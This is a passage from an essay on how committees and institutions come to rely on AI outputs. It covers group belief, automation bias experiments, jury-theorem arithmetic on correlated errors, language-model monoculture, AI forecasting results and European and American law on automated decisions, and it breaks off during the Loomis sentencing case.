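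Lackey ties group belief more closely to what members believe. On her account, a group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the combined grounds for their beliefs are not substantively incoherent. The planning committee has accepted the claim that Mill Lane is dry and acted on it, but by this definition the committee does not believe it, because no member does.

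Lackey's condition about grounds is easy to meet when group members rely on the same AI output. If two members believe that a child is at risk only because a tool flagged the family, their grounds cannot conflict, since they are the same. The condition excludes groups whose members agree for incompatible reasons, so a group whose members all rely on one weak reason can still meet it.

Jennifer Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, doubts that members' incompatible reasons should rule out group belief. The members of an anti-vaccination group might all hold that a vaccine does not prevent serious illness, half because they think the company faked its data and half because they think the illness is not serious. Nagel thinks we could still say that the group believes the claim, though irrationally, because the claim unites its members and explains what they do.

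Nagel also describes how Philip Morris could get around Lackey's account by filling its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless. On Lackey's account, the company would then believe its own statements, but it would be no less responsible for them. If so, our sense of who is responsible may be a poor guide to what a group believes. A council could do something similar without replacing anybody, by choosing a tool that rarely flags families and then sincerely believing that few children are at risk.

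We sometimes say an organisation knows something that nobody in it believes. Nagel thinks Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference, because its systems registered her searches and her route and changed how they dealt with her afterwards. Probably no employee has any belief about her dinner. She considers whether software such as Google Maps counts among a company's operative members, and whether people have created a kind of agent that our ordinary ideas about belief do not fit, but she leaves the question open.

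Mohammad Shokri proposes a condition that suits the planning committee better. A group believes a claim if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe it "given some G-based considerations", where G is the group, and also believe that the majority thinks the same. Each councillor can honestly say that, given the map the committee has agreed to use, Mill Lane is dry. This explains why the councillors don't feel they are lying when they approve the houses. Shokri's condition also means that a committee can acquire a belief by choosing which map to use, which brings back part of Lackey's worry.

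A group can use a claim as a premise whether or not it believes the claim, so Lackey's objection does not affect whether the committee relied on the map. The objection matters when an institution describes its own state of mind. Suppose every official who handles Ms Reed's case thinks she is honest, but the council writes to her that it believes she is a fraud risk. If Lackey is right, the council cannot defend the letter as sincere merely because it adopted the risk score through its procedures.

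### What an institution adds to one person's reliance

A social worker may rely on the same risk score that a council adopts, but the council's position differs in four ways.

- Records. The social worker can change her mind over lunch and leave no trace. The council's minutes go on telling people that the Doyles are at high risk until somebody corrects them.
- Roles. The council's rules determine who may use the score, who may depart from it and whose signature turns it into a decision. A new panel member takes on those rules whatever she thinks of the tool.
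- Persistence. When the social worker leaves, her trust in the tool leaves with her. If the whole panel resigns, its successors will find the flag in the file and may act on it, though nobody who accepted it still works there.
- Reasons. The social worker need not explain a hunch to anyone. A council often has to tell the person affected why it decided as it did, and whatever it writes becomes something that she can challenge and that other officials may repeat.

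These differences affect how an error gets corrected. A colleague can correct the social worker by showing her that the score was wrong. But for the council, someone with authority has to amend the file, tell the people who have already used it and perhaps change the rule that let the score in. If nobody has that job, the council may continue to act on the error even though every member knows about it.

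### Automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, but adds that organisations can also favour a system's output despite contradictory information. Experiments on automation bias mostly concern individuals. They measure whether people follow an output when other evidence available to them should have led them to reject it.

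In *Automation*, an early report for NASA, Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The aid still prevented more errors than it introduced, as students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

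Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the results measure how people respond when a trusted system starts to fail, not how often this happens in hospitals.

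Training doctors about AI does not make them immune to its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. Seeing a wrong answer could harm anyone's reasoning, so the scores don't measure how much evidence the doctors ignored.

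Warnings about particular answers may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it flawed. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, they were partly using one AI output as a premise for judging another.

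Wrong advice can also make people stop admitting they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by French and Italian researchers in which the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the advice was wrong, but the near-disappearance of "I don't know" is worrying for committees, because a panel whose members all have an opinion on *p* will see no reason to seek more evidence.

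People can still do better with AI assistance than without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking default judgments, which a court gives against someone who has not responded to a claim. The reviewers followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Assisted reviewers generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone.

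### Whether discussion corrects a wrong output

Adding people to a decision does not reliably protect against automation bias. Discussion can correct a wrong output or reinforce it, and the experiments suggest that much depends on whether a member who notices the error can prove it to the others.

Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls and a co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The second person made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. Instructing students to verify what the aid told them, or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen, made no significant difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but did not reduce omission errors. The pairs shared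 a task but did not have to reach a decision through discussion, so they were more like two officials initialling the same form than a committee.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied groups that had to agree. Online workers predicted whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. They saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American states have used. Of the 326 participants, 93 decided alone and 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom until all members chose the same answer.

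| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Departed from it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the tool more often whether it was right or wrong. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, as one would expect with a tool that was right in only 56.7% of the cases. Following it more often led the groups to almost as many additional errors as additional correct answers. With a more accurate tool, the same habit would have improved their results.

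Members sometimes used the tool to break a deadlock, which may partly explain the groups' behaviour. One wrote in the chat, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Because some participants dropped out, 49 of the groups had three members and 43 had only two. A rough calculation of how much this could matter assumes that members held the same views they would have held alone, groups of three went with the majority, and pairs who disagreed went with the tool. Individuals followed wrong advice 53% of the time. If members' errors were independent, a group of three would follow it about 54% of the time and a pair 78% of the time (1 − 0.47²). The average across all groups would be 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. The same assumptions give 74% for overall agreement with the tool, compared with an observed 73%.

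If that is what happened, the groups followed the tool because they needed an answer and their members could not agree on one, not because discussion made anyone more credulous. The calculation cannot prove this, since the logs also show members opening the discussion with the tool's prediction or citing it to support their own views. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a good test, because tie-breaking should have made the pairs follow the tool much more often.

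Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the tool, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants (about 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for individuals). Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently beforehand followed the tool less but were no more accurate.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added a language model to the chat as a devil's advocate to encourage more argument. Participants now made their own prediction before they saw the risk model's, and a majority vote decided each case. The most useful version challenged the risk model's prediction and replied to what members wrote. Groups that had it held longer discussions and were more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, though the difference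 in accuracy was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). But none of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, and a version that opposed the majority's opinion had no clear effect.

Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions. A chair who judged the new procedure by asking members how the meeting went might well abandon it.

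A more recent experiment found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 working alone and 24 in six teams of four. Everyone wrote down an answer before seeing a simulated chatbot's advice, which was correct for 13 puzzles and wrong for six. Some teams also discussed each puzzle before seeing the advice. AI improved the results of both individuals and teams, but talking with other people improved them more, and the teams treated the chatbot as a minor contributor.

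Six teams are too few to overturn the earlier result, but the type of task may explain much of the difference. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the chatbot is wrong. Nobody can show from a defendant's age and record that he will not reoffend, so a group can't settle the question by proof, and accepting the tool's answer is a convenient way to end the discussion. Birmingham's safety group faced both kinds of claim. A member could have shown that the West Ham match never happened, but could not have disproved the prediction that Maccabi's supporters would be dangerous in Birmingham. The students also met in person and answered individually first, either of which might have helped them resist bad advice.

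When members cannot check an output, they may also reject a correct one. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* describes research by Désirée Zercher, Armin Heinzl and colleagues, who found that people on teams trusted information from an AI only if they could verify it against their own knowledge. Teams are therefore least likely to accept an AI's information when no member already has it, which is when it would be most useful. This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which groups readily followed predictions they could not verify. But those groups had to choose one of two answers and had little knowledge of their own to compare with the tool's predictions.

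Colleagues can restrain overconfidence even when none of them knows the answer. Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) summarises a study in which executives forecast a share price and then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers. Those who consulted ChatGPT made bolder forecasts, while those who talked to their peers made more cautious ones, partly for fear of looking naive. Caution helps only when the bold forecast is wrong, and the same fear could stop a committee member from challenging an output that everyone else accepts.

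In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of several AIs. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The dissenters were AIs, and a human dissenter might have more or less effect. On the child-protection panel, only C doubts that the child is at risk. If the panel's procedure treats the tool's flag as settling that question, the other members may never hear C's reasons.

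## Collective intelligence when members share one AI output

When a panel lets a tool's flag settle whether a child is at risk, it avoids C's mistakes but also loses C's doubts. How much that loss matters depends on why a group can judge better than its individual members.

When several people judge something separately, some err in one direction and some in the other, so their errors cancel. Members also know different things. Tsuchiya and Baba, reviewing earlier research on advice, note that advisers with different information can correct one another's biases, especially when their judgements are uncorrelated. Dissent also helps, because members who see that they disagree have a reason to keep looking.

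### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the effect of independent errors in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the modern version. A group chooses by simple majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the correct one. Every member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent. For a group with an odd number of members *N*, the probability of a correct majority is then

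*P* = Σ C(*N*, *h*) × *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *h*), summed from *h* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* members are right. The theorem states that *P* rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. Thirteen members who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority more than 99% of the time. If *p* is below one half, the effect reverses and larger groups do worse.

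Suppose Ms Reed's panel has five officials instead of three, and each of them, judging alone, is right about 70% of claims. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that half the claims are fraudulent and that the officials err equally often in both directions. The majority is right if three, four or five officials are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
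- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the panel is right 83.7% of the time, although no member does better than 70%.

The way the votes split also shows how far to trust the result.

| Vote | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% |

A panel that divides 3–2 is no more reliable than one official, so it would do well to ring the employer before deciding.

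### When all five adopt the output

The council now buys a fraud tool that is right 80% of the time. Each official sees that the tool has a better record than she does and starts voting with it. Each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the panel's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 80%, so the panel makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 claims instead of 163. This happens because the panel used to be wrong only when at least three members were wrong about the same claim, and now it is wrong whenever the tool is.

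The panel also appears more certain than before. It votes 5–0 on every claim, so the 3–2 votes that used to prompt a second look no longer occur. Unanimous decisions used to be right 98.6% of the time but are now right 80% of the time, and a chair who relies on the old rate will be badly misled.

A better use of the tool is to give it one vote among six and count that vote at its proper weight. Bayes' theorem supplies the weight. Starting from even odds, a vote of "fraudulent" from a source with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds of fraud by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote of "honest" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count as

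log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the panel should choose the side with the larger total. Grofman and colleagues describe this as the rule that makes a correct group decision most likely, provided that errors are independent.

With natural logarithms, an official's vote has a weight of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the tool's vote has a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, or about 1.6 officials. The tool's vote therefore decides the outcome when the officials split 3–2, but not when they split 4–1 or 5–0. At least four officials are right in 52.8% of claims. They split 3–2, one way or the other, in 44.1%, and the tool is right in 80% of those. The panel's accuracy is therefore 0.528 + 0.441 × 0.8 = 88.1%, which is better than the tool or the officials alone.

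### A more accurate tool

The case for keeping the officials' votes weakens as the tool improves.

| Tool's accuracy | Officials ignore it | Officials adopt it | It has a weighted vote | Official majorities that outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.7% | 80% | 88.1% | 4–1 and 5–0 |
| 90% | 83.7% | 90% | 92.5% | 4–1 and 5–0 |
| 95% | 83.7% | 95% | 95.6% | 5–0 only |
| 99% | 83.7% | 99% | 99% | None |

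Once the tool is right more than 83.7% of the time, adopting its answers is more accurate than ignoring them. Weighting its answers together with the officials' votes is still better until the tool reaches about 98.6% accuracy, when it should overrule even a unanimous panel. But at 95%, the officials' votes prevent only about six mistakes in 1,000 claims, and a council could reasonably decide that five people's time is worth more than that.

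The weights are hard to set in practice because the panel has to know how accurate everyone is. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that people tend to overvalue their own estimates and undervalue advice, so officials who set the weights by intuition would probably give the tool too little weight. Grofman and colleagues describe how to estimate each member's accuracy without an answer key, using how often she agrees with the majority. This method fails when members copy the tool, because if all five do so, the tool always agrees with the majority and looks infallible.

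Real officials would probably follow the tool on some claims and not others. Suppose each official copies the 80% tool with some fixed probability and otherwise judges for herself, and that the tool has no vote.

| Chance that an official copies the tool | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

A little copying helps because it makes each member more accurate while leaving most of their errors independent. In a large group, though, it takes surprisingly little copying to do harm. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, each voter is right 60% of the time and has a 20% chance of following an opinion leader who is also right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the others vote correctly, so the majority is wrong too, and the electorate is right only as often as its leader.

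### When errors overlap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. A secret ballot, or a rule against discussing the case, therefore does not make errors independent. For example, a forged payslip may fool all five officials who read it, and may also lead the AI tool to a wrong output.

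Suppose one claim in five is misleading, meaning that its papers make an honest claim look false or a false one look honest. Each official is right on 30% of the misleading claims and 80% of the rest, while the tool is right on 40% and 90%. Overall, each official is still right 70% of the time and the tool 80%. But the officials' majority is now right only 78.6% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 81.6% of the time instead of 88.1%. Adopting the tool's answers is now more accurate than ignoring them.

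Adding officials would not help much here. A very large panel would be right on nearly all the ordinary claims and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy would level off at about 80%. The encyclopedia describes a revised jury theorem with this result and remarks that "the group cannot beat the facts". *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much a correlated group is worth. If γ is the correlation between votes, the shares of votes in a group of *n* members vary as much as those in a group of

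*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent members. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. That alone does not stop a large group from approaching the truth. A permanent limit appears only if the shared causes sometimes push members below one half, as the misleading papers do.

Human errors overlap, often heavily. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined people labelling images, people judging the emotion portrayed in short clips, and volunteers forecasting world events. Three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent labellers of the same accuracy would have been. In the other two groups, the figure was 2.7 times. Some images are hard for everybody, but the result still means that the five independent officials are an ideal, and that a real panel probably loses less accuracy by sharing an output than the fall from 83.7% to 80%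 suggests.

For the forecasters, the study could separate the effect of a shared method from the effect of shared information. After it adjusted for question difficulty and individual skill, forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so the difference could have another cause. Still, an AI output that all the members read before a meeting is more like a teammate's forecast than a training course, because it gives them all the same information.

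Groups also have trouble recovering from a bad common start. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) measured how far each group's first estimates lay, on average, from the evidence. People in groups that started further away did worse, even after accounting for their own starting bias and confidence, partly because their peers' opinions influenced them more. If the panel sees the tool's answer first, any error in it becomes a common starting point. Asking the officials to write down their own views beforehand takes a few minutes and protects the independence that the weighted vote depends on.

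### Asking several models

A council might hope to restore independence by consulting several AI models and trusting them when they agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' mistakes differ. They used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71, and had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

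In the collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

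Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer will attract good models that have nothing else in common. The reason matters little for a council, since two models that make the same mistake are little better than one. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact figures are old. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite a more recent measurement in which frontier models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions. They caution that such rates also reflect shared training data and the number of possible answers.

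Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade the others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases. A user who takes any such split as a sign of failure would therefore distrust an excellent panel. Too little dissent can be a worse sign, because if a panel of models splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill, its members are probably making the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues call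 this shortfall a "dissent deficit", and a council could look for one by running its models on old cases.

### One model in many institutions

Errors can also overlap between institutions when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. A job applicant whom one firm misjudges can usually try another, but if every firm uses the same screening model, they may all reject her for the same reason.

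Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the firms ranked them with randomly chosen language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so not all of these rejections were unfair. The share with no interviews was a little higher when the firms used models from one company, and much higher when they all used the same model.

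The effects changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose among offers. A single shared model was the worst language-model arrangement for the firms, which were less likely to hire the applicants human raters thought best. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical prediction that monoculture could harm the firms that take part in it. But the firms did best with the latest models because those models were more accurate, even though their errors overlapped more than those of a random selection of models.

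When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because anyone wanted by one firm was wanted by all of them and could choose. But sending more applications helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely under random rankings. Monoculture most hurts the people whom the shared model underrates, and neither persistence nor applying to other employers helps them much.

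The market results don't apply to councils that buy the same fraud tool, because councils don't compete for claimants. The first result does apply, since Ms Reed could move to another district and get the same score there.

### Information that members keep to themselves

So far the officials have only voted, but a panel can also talk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even short discussions can make groups more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation works by spreading each member's sources to the others, so a group gains most from it when its members begin with different sources.

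Groups often fail to pool what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups choosing between candidates tend to miss the best one when the facts in that candidate's favour are scattered among the members, because the discussion focuses on what everybody already knows.

Suppose a three-member panel must place a child with a foster family or with her grandmother. All three members know the same two reasons for the foster family. Each also knows one reason for the grandmother that the others don't, one from a phone call, one from a home visit and one from a talk with the school. If all the reasons are equally strong, each member sees two for the foster family and one for the grandmother. They immediately agree on the foster family, even though together they know three reasons for the grandmother and only two for the foster family.

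An AI summary of the file could make this worse. The file holds the two reasons everybody knows, and the summary repeats them clearly at the top of the agenda. Even if the summary is accurate and the panel is right to trust it, it makes what the members have in mind more alike. Asking a second model to check the summary wouldn't help, since the missing facts aren't in the file. A tool that asked each member for notes before the meeting and circulated one combined list would have the opposite effect, because every member would see all five reasons.

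### When adopting the output is the better policy

A committee would do well to take the AI's answer on some questions. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments that compare AI bots with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, they had scored −20.03.

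*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots came closer still in the summer tournament, at −0.26, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes from these results and the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

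Few committees contain ten professional forecasters. Even before the spring results, Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* ranked bots ahead of the public, though behind the best forecasters. A city finance committee guessing next year's inflation would therefore probably do better to adopt the bots' median forecast than to vote on its members' hunches. In the earlier example's terms, the tool is now more accurate than the panel's majority, and the panel would need good evidence of its own to improve on it.

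Combining several forecasts explains part of the bots' success. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, and four of them still did in the summer. Bigger teams were not better, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08 because most of the bots it added were weaker. This limits how well the jury theorem applies in practice, since the theorem assumes that new members are as good as the old ones.

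Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a doubt about where the bots' accuracy comes from. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of skilled humans, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reports that when GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, was shown prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A forecast copied from a good market is still a good forecast, but the finance committee would be wrong to treat the bot's agreement with the market as independent confirmation.

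It is less clear whether these results extend to conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander lists these among the things researchers still need to test. Many committee decisions depend on such forecasts. The Doyles' committee, for example, wants to know whether the children would be safer if a support worker visited.

### An AI that combines members' views

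An AI system can also start from the members' own opinions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants write their opinions on a social or political issue. The system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticise it, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements.

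In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many changed their views after using the system, and their groups became less divided. Division did not fall in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

The fraud tool gives the panel a claim about Ms Reed that the officials may be unable to check. The Habermas Machine gives a group a claim about what its members could agree on, and each member can compare it with her own opinion and object. If the machine works as intended, it relies on the members' separate judgements, so it does not replace them the way an adopted score does.

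But a statement can win approval without being accurate. If all five officials believe the same forged payslip, a system designed to find common ground will easily produce a well-written statement that repeats their mistake. The experiments used political questions with no agreed right answer, so they could not measure whether the groups became more often correct. They counted convergence as success, but on a factual question convergence could even do harm if the panel votes afterwards and treats the larger majority as stronger evidence.

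Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of deliberation, which a written statement does not supply. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that despite much speculation, little empirical work has tested language models in such roles. One large experiment is good evidence that people like the statements, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a council whose members know one another, bargain and face voters.

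A group statement can also become a premise that others then act on. If a residents' panel sends the council an agreed text on a new bus lane, the councillors may treat it as what residents want, without knowing that two of the five members signed reluctantly. The panel could report its vote in one line beneath the text.

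## How law separates advice from decision

When an AI output affects someone, their rights may depend on whether the output was the decision itself or only advice to the person who made it. Under European and British data protection law, people can ask for a human to review a significant decision that a machine made alone. If an official made the decision with a machine's advice, that right usually does not apply. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review therefore helps to determine whether a decision was "solely automated" and can also be a legal duty in itself.

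An organisation can reduce its obligations by putting a person between the output and the decision. A lot of money can depend on whether that person's involvement counts under the law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to the European rule on automated decisions.

A hypothetical loan application shows how the rules differ. Mr Lang asks a bank for €8,000. A credit agency's model estimates that he has an 81% chance of repaying. The bank refuses anyone below 85% unless a loan officer finds a reason to make an exception. An officer reads the score, spends two minutes on the file and signs the refusal. Last year the bank's officers refused 980 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below 85%.

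### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

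A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA could defend itself in this way. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU examined the article's three conditions in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
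2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so this condition was met too.

A credit score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank's behaviour matters only to the third condition. A loan officer's signature does not change how the agency calculated the score, so the agency has probably made an automated decision about Mr Lang.

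The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score only counted as preparation for a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Treating the score as a decision closes this gap. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with proper safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring qualified as such a law.

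It is less clear how much influence a score must have to meet the "strongly" standard. The 98% refusal rate at Mr Lang's bank does not settle this, because people with low scores often have low incomes and old debts as well. If the officers would have refused 900 of the same 1,000 applicants without seeing a score, the score added only 80 refusals. The CJEU did not have to separate these effects, because it took the German court's findings about the banks as given.

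The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do with the score. Suppose officers at a second bank approve 400 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. The agency might then be deciding about Mr Lang when he applies to the first bank and only advising when he applies to the second, even though it gave both banks the same 81%.

### What the person can find out

An Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which seems inconsistent with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain enough, but the firm gave her no further information. The Vienna court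 that had to enforce the ruling asked the CJEU what a proper explanation must contain.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell Mr Lang that he would have scored 86% if he had been in his current job for three years instead of one.

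A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's. The CJEU ruled that a law cannot decide the outcome in advance, as an Austrian law did when it normally favored trade secrets.

Mr Lang could learn from an explanation of this kind exactly what lowered his score and still not know whether the officer would have refused him anyway. The agency varies his data to see whether the score changes. The counterfactual test for an operative premise is similar, but it removes the score to see whether the decision changes. Mr Lang could use the explanation to correct a wrong date of employment, but it would be less useful for challenging the 85% cutoff, which reflects the bank's view of how much risk to accept.

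### Considering a score without relying on it

American courts approached the problem through the right to a fair sentence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, the risk tool that Chiang and colleagues later used in their group experiment. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

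The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

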